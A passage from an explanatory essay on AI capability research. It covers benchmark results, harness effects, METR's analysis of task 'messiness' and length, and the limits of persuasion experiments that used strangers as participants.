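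The barrier didn't last. The foundation reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, both using the same standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. Much of the remaining difficulty was apparently keeping track of a long session. A list of the hardest tasks for AI can therefore go out of date in half a year, whether or not the tasks involve people.

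METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has studied which features of a task go with failure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first used the time that skilled people need for a task to predict how often models succeed at it. They then scored each task for "messiness" by counting how many of sixteen complications it had, such as a changing environment, mistakes that can't be undone, a limited number of tries, and no way to check an answer before submitting it. The average task had 3.2 complications and the messiest had 8. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

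Among tasks that take people equally long, AI success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each extra complication. The number of complications explained only about a quarter of the variation in success rates that task length left unexplained. The researchers chose complications they expected to trouble the models of the day, so the 8-point estimate is probably too high for other models.

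None of these tasks required cooperating or competing with a human. Two of the sixteen complications concern other agents (coordinating with them in real time, and facing opponents who exploit mistakes), but in these tasks those agents could only be programs. So the models had trouble with complications that didn't involve anyone's emotions. The analysis adds all sixteen complications into one score, so it can't show which ones lowered performance, but after examining the failures the researchers suspect poor feedback. Two of the hardest tasks for their length asked the model to identify a hidden mathematical function when every test of a guess carried a penalty. Models also tended to guess how software worked and read the instructions only after an error.

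Messy tasks were also longer on average, so the effects of messiness and length are hard to separate completely. Performance improved at about the same speed on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. If messiness were a different kind of barrier, progress on the messier half should have slowed or stopped.

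Making a task messier for people may even help a machine. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and removed a hint about which report to read. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded 50% of the time instead of 34%, because the hint had led it to search for the wrong title and then guess.

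### Friends, colleagues and strangers

A fair test of the popular argument would keep the task the same and change only whether people take part. Apart from the one between the two vending businesses, hardly any of these comparisons come close. ARC-AGI-3, for example, has no people in it, but it also differs from a chat about policy in its length, its feedback and how much the model has read about the subject.

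The social tasks tested so far are also easy to test. A 14-minute conversation fits into a paid survey, and the participants have agreed to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to people who would refuse such a conversation, or to persuaders such as experienced negotiators. They did not test speech or in-person meetings, where a human may gain from being in the room. The persuaders were always strangers, while much persuasion happens between friends or between doctors and patients.

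It may matter a great deal that the people in these experiments were strangers, because people get much better at a task when they know its history. METR gave some of its own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took between 5 and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. AI agents did about as well as expected when the jobs were measured by the contractors' times, but worse when they were measured by the maintainers' times. Strangers likewise lack what people learn about each other over the years, so they have to rely on general skills, at which a model trained on a vast amount of text should do well. None of these experiments compared an AI with someone's old friend, or with a manager who had worked with the same team for ten years.
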